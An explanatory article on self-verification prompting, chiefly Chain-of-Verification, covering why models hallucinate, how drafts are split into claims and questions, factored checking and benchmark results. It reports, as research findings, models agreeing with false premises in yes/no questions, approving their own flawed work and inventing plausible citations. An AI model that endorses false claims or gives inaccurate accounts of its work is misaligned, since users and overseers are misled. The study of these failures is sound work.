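# Self-Verification Prompting: How Language Models Check and Rewrite Their Own Factual Claims

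## What is self-verification prompting, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Self-verification prompting asks a language model to check its own factual claims. It is meant to reduce hallucination, where a model presents a false statement as fact. The model drafts an answer, turns the claims in the draft into questions, answers those questions from memory and then rewrites the draft. A single model does all of this, without retraining or a search engine. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues at Meta AI and ETH Zürich introduced the best-known version in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023).

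### Why models produce fluent falsehoods

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. To compute these probabilities, the model uses billions of stored numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. A prompt is the text a person or another program gives the model to continue. It may contain a question or an instruction, and it often includes a few worked examples of the desired output. Prompting changes the model's input but not its weights.

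Predicting text well takes knowledge about the world, but some facts follow patterns and others don't. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) contrasts spelling, which models rarely get wrong, with birthdays. If someone's birthday never appeared in the training text, the right date and the 364 wrong ones make equally good sentences. The paper proves a lower bound on the resulting errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining, the long first stage of training, should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The bound holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. It doesn't prove that hallucination is unavoidable, since a model that always output "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would be a very poor model of human text.

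Kalai and colleagues argue that later training can fail to cure the habit because the usual tests reward guessing. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance is worth zero. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

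Other explanations are compatible with this one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, and evidence that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, a preference that training on their ratings then reinforces. It also notes that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. Self-verification prompting depends on some signal of this kind, because asking a model to check its claims would be useless if no question could distinguish the false ones from the true ones.

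### Answering with the book closed

All of this checking is closed-book, meaning the model answers from what it learned in training, without search or documents. The term comes from Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, who compared it to an exam where the student must memorise everything beforehand. They trained models of several sizes to answer trivia questions. On one set, the score rose from 29.1% for a model with 220 million parameters to 50.1% for one with 11 billion. So the weights store facts, and bigger models store more of them. But they also pointed out that training doesn't guarantee that a model has learned any particular fact, and that their model made up realistic-looking answers when it was unsure.

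Closed-book recall has improved a lot since then. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models without tools on 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software, and the best accuracy was 39%. Claude Fable 5.1 reaches 68% on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), the harder version current in late 2026. The real improvement is larger than this 29-point difference, because the revision removed questions that had become too easy. Models should do better on everyday queries, since the benchmark is hard by design. Still, the best model fails to give a fully correct answer to about a third of the benchmark's questions, and a self-check has to draw on the same memory.

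### The chain in notation

*M*(…) means one run of the model on the text in the brackets. The input also includes an instruction or some worked examples, which the notation leaves out.

| Stage | Notation | What goes in, what comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | *d* = *M*(*q*) | The query *q* goes in; the draft *d* comes out |
| Plan | (*c*₁, *v*₁), …, (*c*ₙ, *v*ₙ) = *M*(*q*, *d*) | Query and draft go in; claims *c* and verification questions *v* come out |
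| Answer | *a*ᵢ = *M*(*v*ᵢ) | One verification question goes in; its answer *a*ᵢ comes out |
| Rewrite | *f* = *M*(*q*, *d*, *v*₁, *a*₁, …, *v*ₙ, *a*ₙ) | Query, draft, questions and answers go in; the final text *f* comes out |

A claim here is a single statement in the draft that can be true or false by itself. After answering the questions, the model must compare each claim with the answer to its question. This cross-check can happen in a separate prompt or during the rewrite, without being written out. The third row of the table shows factored checking, in which each question gets a separate prompt that does not contain the draft. Some other variants of Chain-of-Verification include the draft in the prompt.

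Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate the chain with a query that ChatGPT got wrong, which asks for the names of some politicians born in New York City. The draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others. Clinton's place on the list implies that she was born in New York City, so that claim needs testing even though no sentence states it. In the planning stage, the model writes a question for each name, asking where that person was born. It then correctly answers Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg. Only Queens is in New York City, so the rewritten list drops Clinton and Bloomberg and opens with Trump, followed by Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

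ChatGPT could already supply the correct birthplaces. It gave them when asked about one person at a time, but still listed Clinton and Bloomberg when the original query was reworded. This example is hand-picked, so it illustrates a success without showing how often the method works.

Some papers describe the answering stage in grander terms. *Enhancing Factual Accuracy and Citation Generation in LLMs via Multi-Stage Self-Verification* (García, Shi and Feng, 2025) sets out four stages much like those above and calls the third an internal simulation of fact-checking. The paper is useful only for its wording, because it describes its own experimental results as fabricated. Internal simulation means that the same model generates more text from the same weights, without looking anything up. The method also has the model attach a plausible source to each claim, possibly a hypothetical web address.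 Such a citation is another claim from memory, and arguably a worse one, because readers will take it as a sign that somebody checked a source.

So the check can bring out a fact that the model's weights already hold, as it did with Clinton's birthplace, but it cannot supply one they lack. Dhuliawala and colleagues concede that the model's overall capabilities limit any improvement.

### Where the idea came from

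The name "self-verification" comes from work on arithmetic word problems. In *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022) had a model produce several candidate answers to a problem and then test each by working backwards. In their example, Jackie has 10 apples, the problem asks how many more she has than Adam, and the candidates are 18 and 2. The method turns each candidate into a statement ("Jackie has 18 apples more than Adam"), adds it to the problem, replaces the 10 with an X and asks the model to solve for X several times. The model recovered the 10 four times with the candidate 2 and once with 18, so the method selects 2.

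Self-verification raised one model's accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems from 60.8% to 65.1%, though an older model gained almost nothing. The method relies on problems whose parts constrain one another, so a hidden number can be recovered by subtraction, but there is no equation for recovering a birthplace. For general questions, the method instead asks the model whether all the statements, including the candidate answer, are correct. This raised the better model's score on a commonsense test by only 0.4 points.

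Weng's method picks among finished answers. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced rewriting, with one model drafting an answer, writing feedback on it and revising it for up to four rounds. The average gain across seven tasks was about 20 percentage points, much of it from tasks like making a dialogue reply more engaging or working a list of required words into a sentence. On mathematics, GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the feedback, since ChatGPT commented that everything looked good in 94% of cases when it reviewed its own solutions. The model could repair errors better than it could find them, and the gain rose above five points when an outside source told it whether its answer was wrong.

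Chain-of-Verification followed in September 2023 and cites both earlier papers. It keeps the draft and the rewrite from Self-Refine but replaces the open-ended critique with narrow factual questions. A question like "Where was Michael Bloomberg born?" doesn't invite a yes the way "Is this good?" does. The paper reported fewer false statements in lists, short answers and biographies.

### Three methods it resembles

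Chain-of-thought prompting has a similar name but does a different job. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put worked solutions in the prompt, such as this one: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then writes out its own steps before answering a new problem, but it doesn't check the answer afterwards. The technique has since become standard, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Wei and colleagues also tried putting the reasoning after the answer, and it did about as well as no reasoning at all, presumably because the model had already written the answer. Self-verification prompting also generates its extra text after an answer, so without the rewriting stage that text wouldn't improve the answer either.

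Majority voting, or self-consistency, means asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 solutions to each problem, which raised the score of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% on the same school mathematics set that Weng and colleagues used. The backward check that Weng and colleagues tested had a much smaller effect, and it added only 0.3 points when they combined it with voting. But voting only works if a program can count answers as identical. Two samples of a biography will never match word for word, and Wang and colleagues note that extending the vote to open-ended text would require some measure of whether two texts agree. Self-verification prompting avoids this problem by breaking the text into claims and asking a different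 question about each.

Retrieval adds information by giving the model documents to work from. *NanoKnow* (2026), a test of small models, reports that every model became much more accurate when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, with the largest relative gains in the smaller models. Dhuliawala and colleagues deliberately left search out of their experiments and described it as the obvious next addition.

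### Precision, recall, FActScore and abstention

Precision is the share of items in an answer that are correct. Recall is the share of all correct items that the answer includes. Suppose twelve politicians fit a query, and a draft names ten people, six of them correctly. Its precision is 6/10, or 60%, and its recall is 6/12, or 50%. A self-check then removes three of the four wrong names and, by mistake, one of the right ones. Six names remain and five are correct, so precision rises to 83% while recall falls to 42%. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the user minds a wrong name more than a missing one.

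Long answers need a different unit. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information, so marking whole sentences right or wrong would lose a lot. They split each text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and checked every one against Wikipedia. For a single response *y*,

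FActScore(*y*) = 100 × (atomic facts that the source supports) ÷ (all atomic facts in *y*),

and a model's score is the average over its responses. ChatGPT scored 58.3 on biographies of 183 people. Its score fell from about 80 for the best-known people to 16 for the most obscure. Every fact has equal weight, however trivial, and a true statement missing from Wikipedia can count as an error. The two steps, which *OpenFActScore* (2025) labels generation and validation of atomic facts, closely resemble self-verification prompting itself, except that validation consults a reference source and a self-check consults the model's memory.

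FActScore measures only precision and excludes abstentions, where the model declines to answer instead of guessing. A model that writes two biographies, one with 6 of 10 facts supported and one with 2 of 10, scores 40. If it declines to write the second, it scores 60, even though the model itself is unchanged. Cutting doubtful claims from a biography can also raise the score, so a FActScore should be reported with the number of facts per response.

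Jackson and colleagues score models by subtracting wrong answers from right ones and dividing by the number of questions, so declining a question neither raises nor lowers the score. In 2025 a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth out of 36. They also report a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get fully right, including those it answered partially or declined. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis lists for late 2026 is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. When a model like that answers short questions and is explicitly told to abstain if unsure, a self-check has very few errors to catch.

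## How does the model find its claims and turn them into questions?

Chain-of-Verification finds the claims and writes the questions in one prompt. Dhuliawala and colleagues show the model three worked examples, each a passage followed by a list that pairs every fact in it with a question. The model then writes the same kind of list for its own draft. For biographies, they give the model one sentence at a time, because a whole biography plus the examples would make the prompt too long. The questions have no fixed wording. If the draft dates the Mexican-American War from 1846 to 1848, the model might ask when the war started and ended.

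The paper compares several ways of wording the questions, but it doesn't measure how many of the draft's claims the list includes. Most of the evidence on that comes from automatic fact-checking, which starts with the same extraction step, so the findings should mostly apply here.

### Splitting a passage by hand

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) sets three requirements for the claims extracted from a text. Each claim must follow from the text. Each must also keep its meaning when it stands alone. Together, the claims must cover everything in the text that someone could check, and leave out the rest.

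*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a procedure in current use. A small Llama 3 model splits each sentence into single statements. It replaces pronouns and incomplete names, restores missing links of time, cause and comparison, and adds context that the text leaves unstated. Finally, it revises each claim to make it concrete enough to verify.

Take this invented draft, which contains one error:

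> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband and won a second Nobel, in Medicine, in 1911. Few scientists have been so inspiring.

A good list would look something like this:

| Claim | Verification question |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | Where was Marie Curie born? |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867 | In what year was Marie Curie born? |
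| Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband | With whom did Marie Curie share the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics? |
| Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Medicine | In which field did Marie Curie win a Nobel Prize in 1911? |

The last question should expose the error, because the 1911 prize was in Chemistry. The questions use "Marie Curie" instead of "she" throughout because, in factored checking, the model answers them without seeing the draft and could not tell who "she" was. The final sentence of the draft produces no claim because it is an opinion.

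"Her husband" stays as it is, although the model could surely supply his name. Metropolitansky and Larson criticise an earlier method for filling such gaps from the model's memory, which can introduce new mistakes. Their extractor, Claimify, adds only what the question or surrounding text implies, and puts these additions in square brackets. If a user asks about celebrities' views on the Middle East and the answer includes "John has called for peace", Claimify may write "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

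Researchers disagree about how finely to split text into claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, define a claim as one event or state together with the details that identify it, so Curie's birthplace and birth year could stay in one claim. Min and colleagues want one piece of information per claim, which would separate them. But splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" obviously contains two claims, but an extractor could also pull out "California exists".

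### Splitting too much, too little or out of context

Some extractors split text into trivial claims. Song and colleagues tested SAFE, which reuses the FActScore extraction prompt and adds a step to clarify vague references. Its output included "Longwood House is a place" and "3.2 is a number". Each claim like this uses up a question but has almost no chance of exposing an error. SAFE also extracted opinions and private anecdotes, such as "My grandpa assembled a TV". When three people compared SAFE's lists with VeriScore's, they preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments.

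Human experts often disagree with how a model splits text into claims. The experts who revised InstructGPT's atomic facts for Min and colleagues merged facts in 34% of cases and split them further in 18%. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) reports that ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and that ChatGPT produced more in 48 of those.

If the model splits a sentence into too few claims, a correct statement can hide an error in the same claim. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that announces a $50 billion stimulus and says unemployment fell to 3.8%. The stimulus could be real and the unemployment figure wrong. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) repeatedly found the checking model accepting a claim with several parts on evidence for only some of them. Asking the model to repair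 its own list of claims doesn't reliably help, because the repair can create new compound claims while breaking up old ones, according to *CREDENCE*.

A claim can also lose its meaning when it is extracted from its paragraph. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer saying that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted the fall without the condition, which turned a hypothetical into a forecast. Four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers by GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and judged 12.68% of them incomplete. About half of the incomplete claims had lost a condition. SAFE also extracted an average of 24.5 facts per answer but missed 1.24, which were links of time or cause between statements. If a draft gets two events right but wrongly says that one caused the other, checking a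 list that omits the link won't reveal the error.

To measure the effect of missing context, Metropolitansky and Larson wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions, and compared the verdicts. With Google as the search engine, the verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13% of claims, depending on the extractor. Some of these differences may be noise, since a longer claim also brings up different web pages, but the figure is close to what Liu and colleagues found by hand.

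The more recent *VetScore* (2026), a system for fact-checking answers to veterinary questions, reports better results. In a hand inspection of 120 text segments and the claims extracted from them, 11 segments (9%) had problems, mostly minor, and no claim was missing or invented. This is a small sample from one field, but it suggests that a well-designed extractor can now handle ordinary factual prose with few serious mistakes.

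### When the extractor corrects the error

Suppose the draft states that Curie won her second Nobel in Medicine, but the extractor writes "Chemistry" because, like other language models, it tends to produce the more probable word. The list now contains a true claim that the draft never made, so the check won't catch the draft's error.

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, wrote a "copy-faithful" prompt to stop the model from silently correcting errors when it extracts claims. The prompt tells the model to take each claim exactly as written, even if the claim looks implausible, incorrect or contradictory, and adds, "Do not fix, rephrase, or interpret claims." The reasoning is sound, but they didn't compare the prompt with an ordinary one, so their results don't show how often extractors silently correct errors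 or how many corrections the instruction prevents.

The harm from a silent correction depends on the later stages. If the model compares the answer "Chemistry" with the extracted claim, the two agree and "Medicine" stays in the draft. The model can still notice the conflict if it compares the answer with the original sentence instead. Keeping the original sentence next to each claim is therefore an easy safeguard with any extraction prompt.

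Copying word for word also conflicts with the same prompt's request for standalone sentences, because a reader can't tell who "she" is in a sentence copied on its own. Oukelmoun and colleagues report that the main bottleneck in their system is pronouns separated from the names they refer to, which cause false contradictions. An instruction to replace pronouns and change nothing else would presumably work better.

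Another approach is to check each claim in the draft's own words, so that no error is lost in rewording. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to mark which words of an answer form a checkable claim. A second probe estimates how likely that claim is to be false. Unlike prompting, this method requires access to the model's internals and training data for the probes. The researchers obtained that data by having a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, label the claims in a large set of answers.

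### Coverage limits correction

If the list of claims leaves out an error, the model writes no question about it. The rewriting model might still change the error by luck, but nothing in the prompt will contradict it. Coverage, the share of checkable information that the claims capture, therefore limits what the chain can correct.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared four claim extractors on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot, running each with GPT-4o. They broke each sentence into pieces of information, labelled each piece as checkable or not, and looked at which pieces the extracted claims contained.

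| Extractor | Claims examined | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable information covered | Uncheckable information left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |

To see what this means for a self-check, call the share of false claims that the check flags its detection rate. Then

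share of errors found = coverage × detection rate.

If a set of drafts contains 100 false statements, 56 of them reach the check at VeriScore's coverage, so even a perfect check finds only 56. At Claimify's coverage, 88 reach the check, so one that detects only 70% of them still finds 61. This assumes that extractors miss false statements as often as true ones, which the experiment didn't test.

VeriScore's low coverage makes some sense because it is meant for scoring models, and a score can still be accurate with some claims missing if the rest are representative. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, still uses it as the main metric and runs it with GPT-5. A newer model may well cover more claims than GPT-4o did. But a self-check can't treat its claims as a sample, because every error it omits stays in the answer.

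Extracting everything also has drawbacks. DnD, which splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt, has the best coverage, but it produced almost four times as many claims as VeriScore, and factored checking runs the model again for each claim. More than a tenth of DnD's claims also didn't follow from the text, so the model would check things the draft doesn't assert.

Claimify looks like the best compromise, although its own developers ran the comparison, and on a single dataset. When a sentence has two possible readings and the context doesn't settle which is right, Claimify extracts nothing from it, even if other parts of the sentence are clear. That is cautious for a fact-checker, but in a self-check it would leave possible errors unchecked.

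Some systems deliberately limit the number of claims they check. Oukelmoun and colleagues stop at ten per answer, or four per sentence if that is fewer. This may be enough for the short summaries they mostly test, but Min and colleagues found an average of 34.7 atomic facts in ChatGPT's biographies, so ten claims of that size would cover less than a third. They also found that facts are less accurate the later they come in a biography, so a list that starts at the top and stops at ten would miss the least accurate part.

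### Does splitting improve the verdict?

Good coverage doesn't guarantee better verdicts, and several studies have found that splitting claims helps little or not at all. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that breaking claims into atomic facts barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on smaller, specialised checkers. Splitting also multiplied the cost by two to four, and the paper recommends against it until it clearly improves accuracy. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that the effect depends on how finely the claims are split and which model checks them.

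Splitting a claim can also reduce accuracy. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found this when it tested yes/no sub-questions on claims about numbers. Some sub-questions concerned side issues, and the model's reasoning drifted towards those. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) helps explain why results vary. Splitting improved verdicts when each sub-claim had its own matching evidence and reliable labels. It could make no difference, or make verdicts worse, when the evidence matched only the claim as a whole or the labels were noisy.

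A closed-book check is likely to be noisy, since its only evidence is the model's memory. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of true claims. If the model splits a true sentence into four claims, and the check's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

Still, these studies mostly involve giving one verdict on a claim that somebody else has already picked out. Self-verification prompting has to repair a paragraph, which requires finding the part that is wrong. A verdict of "false" on the whole Curie passage would be correct but wouldn't identify "Medicine" as the word to change. The case for splitting is therefore stronger here, but only for splits that isolate a possible correction, not ones like "3.2 is a number".

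### What makes a good question

In *DECOMPOSERL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on scores for question quality. Three of the scores measure whether a question is answerable, deals with a single point and receives a correct answer. The researchers multiply these three scores, so a zero on any one makes the product zero. Another score penalises questions that repeat each other.

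The researchers also wanted each question to affect the verdict. At first they had a judge model rate each question's relevance, but it scored nearly all of them about 0.9, including questions that led to the wrong verdict. So they instead removed one question at a time and checked whether the judge could still reach the right verdict from the remaining answers. The trained model matched models about four times its size at verifying claims.

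This training relies on a document that contains the answers. In a closed-book check, the model can answer a question only if it remembers the fact, and you can't tell whether it does from the question's wording. The rest of the advice applies directly. For example, "Where and when was Marie Curie born, and what did she win?" asks three things, and the model could get any of them wrong. A partly correct answer is harder to cross-check.

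### Open questions and yes/no questions

A model can test a claim by asking for the fact ("Where was Marie Curie born?") or by stating it and asking for confirmation ("Was Marie Curie born in Warsaw?"). Dhuliawala and colleagues used Llama 65B to compare the two on their Wiki-Category task, a set of 55 requests such as "Name some Mexican animated horror films". They also tried a fixed rule that asks whether each item answers the question. The figures are the precision of the final lists. In joint checking, the model writes and answers its questions in one prompt that also contains the draft.

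| Type of question | Joint checking | Factored checking |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Yes/no, written by the model | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Open, written by the model | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Open questions did best, but only with factored checking. This makes sense, because without factoring the model can see the draft's answer a few lines above the question. The differences are small, though. In the main results, the factored version kept about two names per request, or about 110 in total. If the yes/no version kept about as many, the gap between 0.19 and 0.22 amounts to three or four names.

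Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute the weakness of yes/no questions to agreement bias, a model's tendency to accept whatever claim a question contains. When they asked ChatGPT for the birth date of Fumio Kishida, a former prime minister of Japan, it correctly gave July 29, 1957. When they asked whether he was born on July 27, 1957, it said yes. Asked openly where John F. Kennedy Jr. was born, it correctly answered Washington, D.C. Asked whether he was born in Boston, it agreed, although it went on to name the Washington hospital where he was born.

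An open question doesn't include the draft's date, so the model has to produce one from memory. If it produces July 29 and the draft has July 27, the mismatch is plain. A yes/no question puts the wrong date into the prompt, and a date two days off looks as plausible as the right one.

These examples are hand-picked, but results from Min and colleagues are consistent with them. They had ChatGPT label the atomic facts in its own biographies as true or false from memory. It scored 25.4 on a scale of 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall for unsupported facts. Labelling every fact as unsupported would have scored 58.3. They note that ChatGPT mostly erred by approving facts it should have rejected.

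The same study contains the best evidence against open questions. Min and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model check facts with true/false prompts, and then with generated questions whose answers it compared with the expected ones. True/false prompts did better in seven of eight comparisons. When the model checked ChatGPT's biographies closed-book (without documents), true/false prompts scored 55.3, generated questions 48.8 and random guessing 50.2, so neither format was much use there.

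The generated questions were often too vague. To test the claim that Samuel Oboh is an architect, the model generated a question about what his job was and got the answer "Vice President". He was both, but the answer didn't match the claim, so the model marked the claim as unsupported.

Yes/no questions tend to let false claims through, while vague open questions raise false alarms about true ones. This may explain why the two studies disagree. Dhuliawala and colleagues measured the precision of a list, which doesn't fall just because the check removes some correct names. A score for labelling facts, however, counts every false alarm as a mistake.

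Making an open question more specific means including more of the claim in it. For example, "In which field did Marie Curie win a Nobel Prize in 1911?" assumes the year is correct. If the draft had the year wrong, the question would repeat the error, and the model might accept it.

Newer models still have this problem, judging by *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026). It tests 2,685 false statements, drawn from exam questions in five languages, in prompts that ask for verification and in prompts that seek information. It reports that models respond to the errors "ambiguously and ineffectively". For the last claim in the Curie list, two questions would be safer, one that leaves out the field and one that leaves out the year.

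## How does the model answer its own questions and rewrite the draft?

After writing the questions, the model answers them, compares the answers with the draft and writes a new text. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested four methods of doing this with Llama 65B. The methods differ mainly in what text is in the model's context while it answers.

### The four variants

In the joint variant, the model writes and answers its questions in response to a single prompt that contains the draft. The worked examples put an answer right after each question, so the model answers each question before writing the next.

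In the two-step variant, the model writes the questions from a prompt containing the query and the draft, then answers them all in a second prompt that contains the questions but not the draft. The model can no longer copy from the draft, but it can still see its own earlier answers, so a mistake in one answer could spread to later ones.

The factored variant puts each question in a separate prompt, so the model can't see its other answers either. Each prompt also includes a few worked question-and-answer pairs. An ordinary program splits up the list of questions, and the prompts can all run at the same time because they don't depend on one another.

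Factor+revise answers the questions in the same way, then adds a separate cross-check prompt for each one. In the other three variants, the model has to detect any conflict while it writes the final text.

| Variant | What the model sees while answering | Where the cross-check happens |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | The draft, all questions so far and their answers | During the rewrite |
| Two-step | All the questions and the answers so far | During the rewrite |
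| Factored | One question | During the rewrite |
| Factor+revise | One question | In a separate prompt for each question |

All four variants end with a rewriting prompt that contains the draft, the questions and the answers. So even in the factored variants, the model works without the draft only while it answers the questions.

### Why a visible draft gets repeated

If the draft says that Marie Curie won her second Nobel in Medicine, keeping the draft in the prompt makes the model more likely to answer "Medicine" when it checks the claim, even if it would have answered "Chemistry" without the draft. An answer copied from the draft will always agree with it, so the agreement is not evidence that the claim is correct.

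Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how often a model changes its answer to a factual question when the prompt shows or hides that answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes belonged to a city, and then asked for a final answer. The second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also had a slot for advice supposedly from another model, which was sometimes left blank. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. It never changed a visible answer when there was no advice.

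Some of the changes in the hidden condition are noise, because the model picks its words partly at random. But Gemma's confidence also changed. With no advice and the first answer hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right. With the answer visible, its confidence was 21 percentage points too high, although the prompt contained no new evidence.

Copying doesn't fully explain this. When the researchers swapped in a wrong answer to a trivial question (which of two numbers is even), Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, so its response still depended on the question. The answer's stated source also mattered. When the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model, Gemma changed it about as often when it was visible as when it was hidden.

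*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found something similar, mostly on mathematics. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. Across 14 open models, the rate of correct answers averaged 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own reply. The gap was small or reversed in models that generate thinking, which is text that works towards an answer before giving it. Tsui had planted these errors, and when he instead moved models' own errors to the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Presenting the draft as somebody else's work is easy and probably helps a little, but models still miss most errors.

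A wrong draft can also make a model less accurate when another model wrote it. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), Cheng, Zhu and colleagues gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions, usually by other models, and told them to verify each before solving the problem afresh. On competition mathematics, most of the open models scored around 10 to 20 percentage points lower than they did without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 17.5% on one problem set. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost between zero and about six points. On a puzzle that asks for an expression equal to 24, the new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without it were.

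Cheng and colleagues then told the models that the draft was wrong. Accuracy still dropped on most of the tests, but not on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. MMLU relies more on knowledge than the other tests do, so this kind of warning may work better for facts than for reasoning.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) offers weaker support for separating the check from the draft. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. On a measure that combines precision and recall, a review in a fresh session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which isn't a significant difference. The fresh session beat a second review in the same session, which scored 21.7%. Song claimed a broader advantage in an earlier version of the paper but narrowed the claim after finding that one run's records couldn't be verified.

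Song's fresh session hid the conversation that had produced the document under review, but it still included the document, which factored checking hides. So the result suggests that a new session isn't enough, but it doesn't test factoring. The case for factoring doesn't depend on any of these effect sizes, since a model can't copy from text it can't see. But the results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro suggest that the benefit is smaller for recent models.

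### How the variants compare

Dhuliawala and colleagues didn't run every variant on every task. The Wikidata task has 56 requests for people with a given profession and birthplace, such as politicians born in Boston. MultiSpanQA has 418 questions that each have several short answers, such as "Who invented the printing press, and in what year?" Its score, F1, combines precision and recall into one number.

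| Variant | Wikidata, precision | Wiki-Category, precision | MultiSpanQA, F1 | Biographies, FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | not tested | not tested |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7 |
| Factor+revise | not tested | not tested | not tested | 71.4 |

All three variants that hide the draft while the model answers its questions beat the joint variant in every comparison the paper makes. This fits the explanation that seeing the draft biases the answers, though the gap on MultiSpanQA is small.

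It's much less clear that each question needs its own prompt. On Wikidata, the two-step variant scored higher than the factored one, but the gap was only about six wrong names across all 56 requests, which is too few to show that either is better. Judging from the average counts, both variants kept about 21 correct names, while two-step left about 38 wrong ones and factored about 44.

The Wiki-Category figures can't settle the question either, because at least one number in each variant's row must be wrong. The paper reports that the two-step variant averaged 0.50 correct and 0.52 wrong names per request, which would be a precision of 0.49, but it lists the precision as 0.21. The factored variant's counts work out to 0.25, but the paper lists 0.22.

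On biographies, the factored variant scored 2.9 points higher than the joint one, but its biographies were shorter, averaging 11.7 facts instead of 12.8. Multiplying the score by the number of facts gives a rough count of supported facts: 7.8 for joint, 7.5 for factored and 8.8 for factor+revise. So factoring alone seems to have raised the score by removing material, while factor+revise, which adds an explicit cross-check, also kept more correct facts.

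The cross-check looks like the most valuable addition, with a gain of 7.7 points, but this is one comparison on one task. Nobody tested a joint variant with an explicit cross-check, so the result doesn't show whether the step would help as much when the model has seen the draft.

### The cross-check

The cross-check prompt contains one fact from the draft, then the words "From another source", then a verification question and its answer. In its worked examples, Dhuliawala and colleagues use three labels:

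- CONSISTENT, followed by the fact
- PARTIALLY CONSISTENT, followed by the part that agrees
- INCONSISTENT, followed by nothing

Suppose a draft claims that Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Medicine, but the model answers "Chemistry" when asked for the field. The cross-check labels the claim partially consistent and outputs only the part that agrees, which is that she won a Nobel Prize in 1911. This output omits "Chemistry", but the model can still use that answer because the rewriting prompt includes it.

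The phrase "From another source" isn't true, because the same model writes both the draft and the answer. The rewriting prompt also uses this phrase, and introduces the draft as "Context". Experiments by Kumaran and colleagues suggest why such wording might help. The bias towards a visible answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model.

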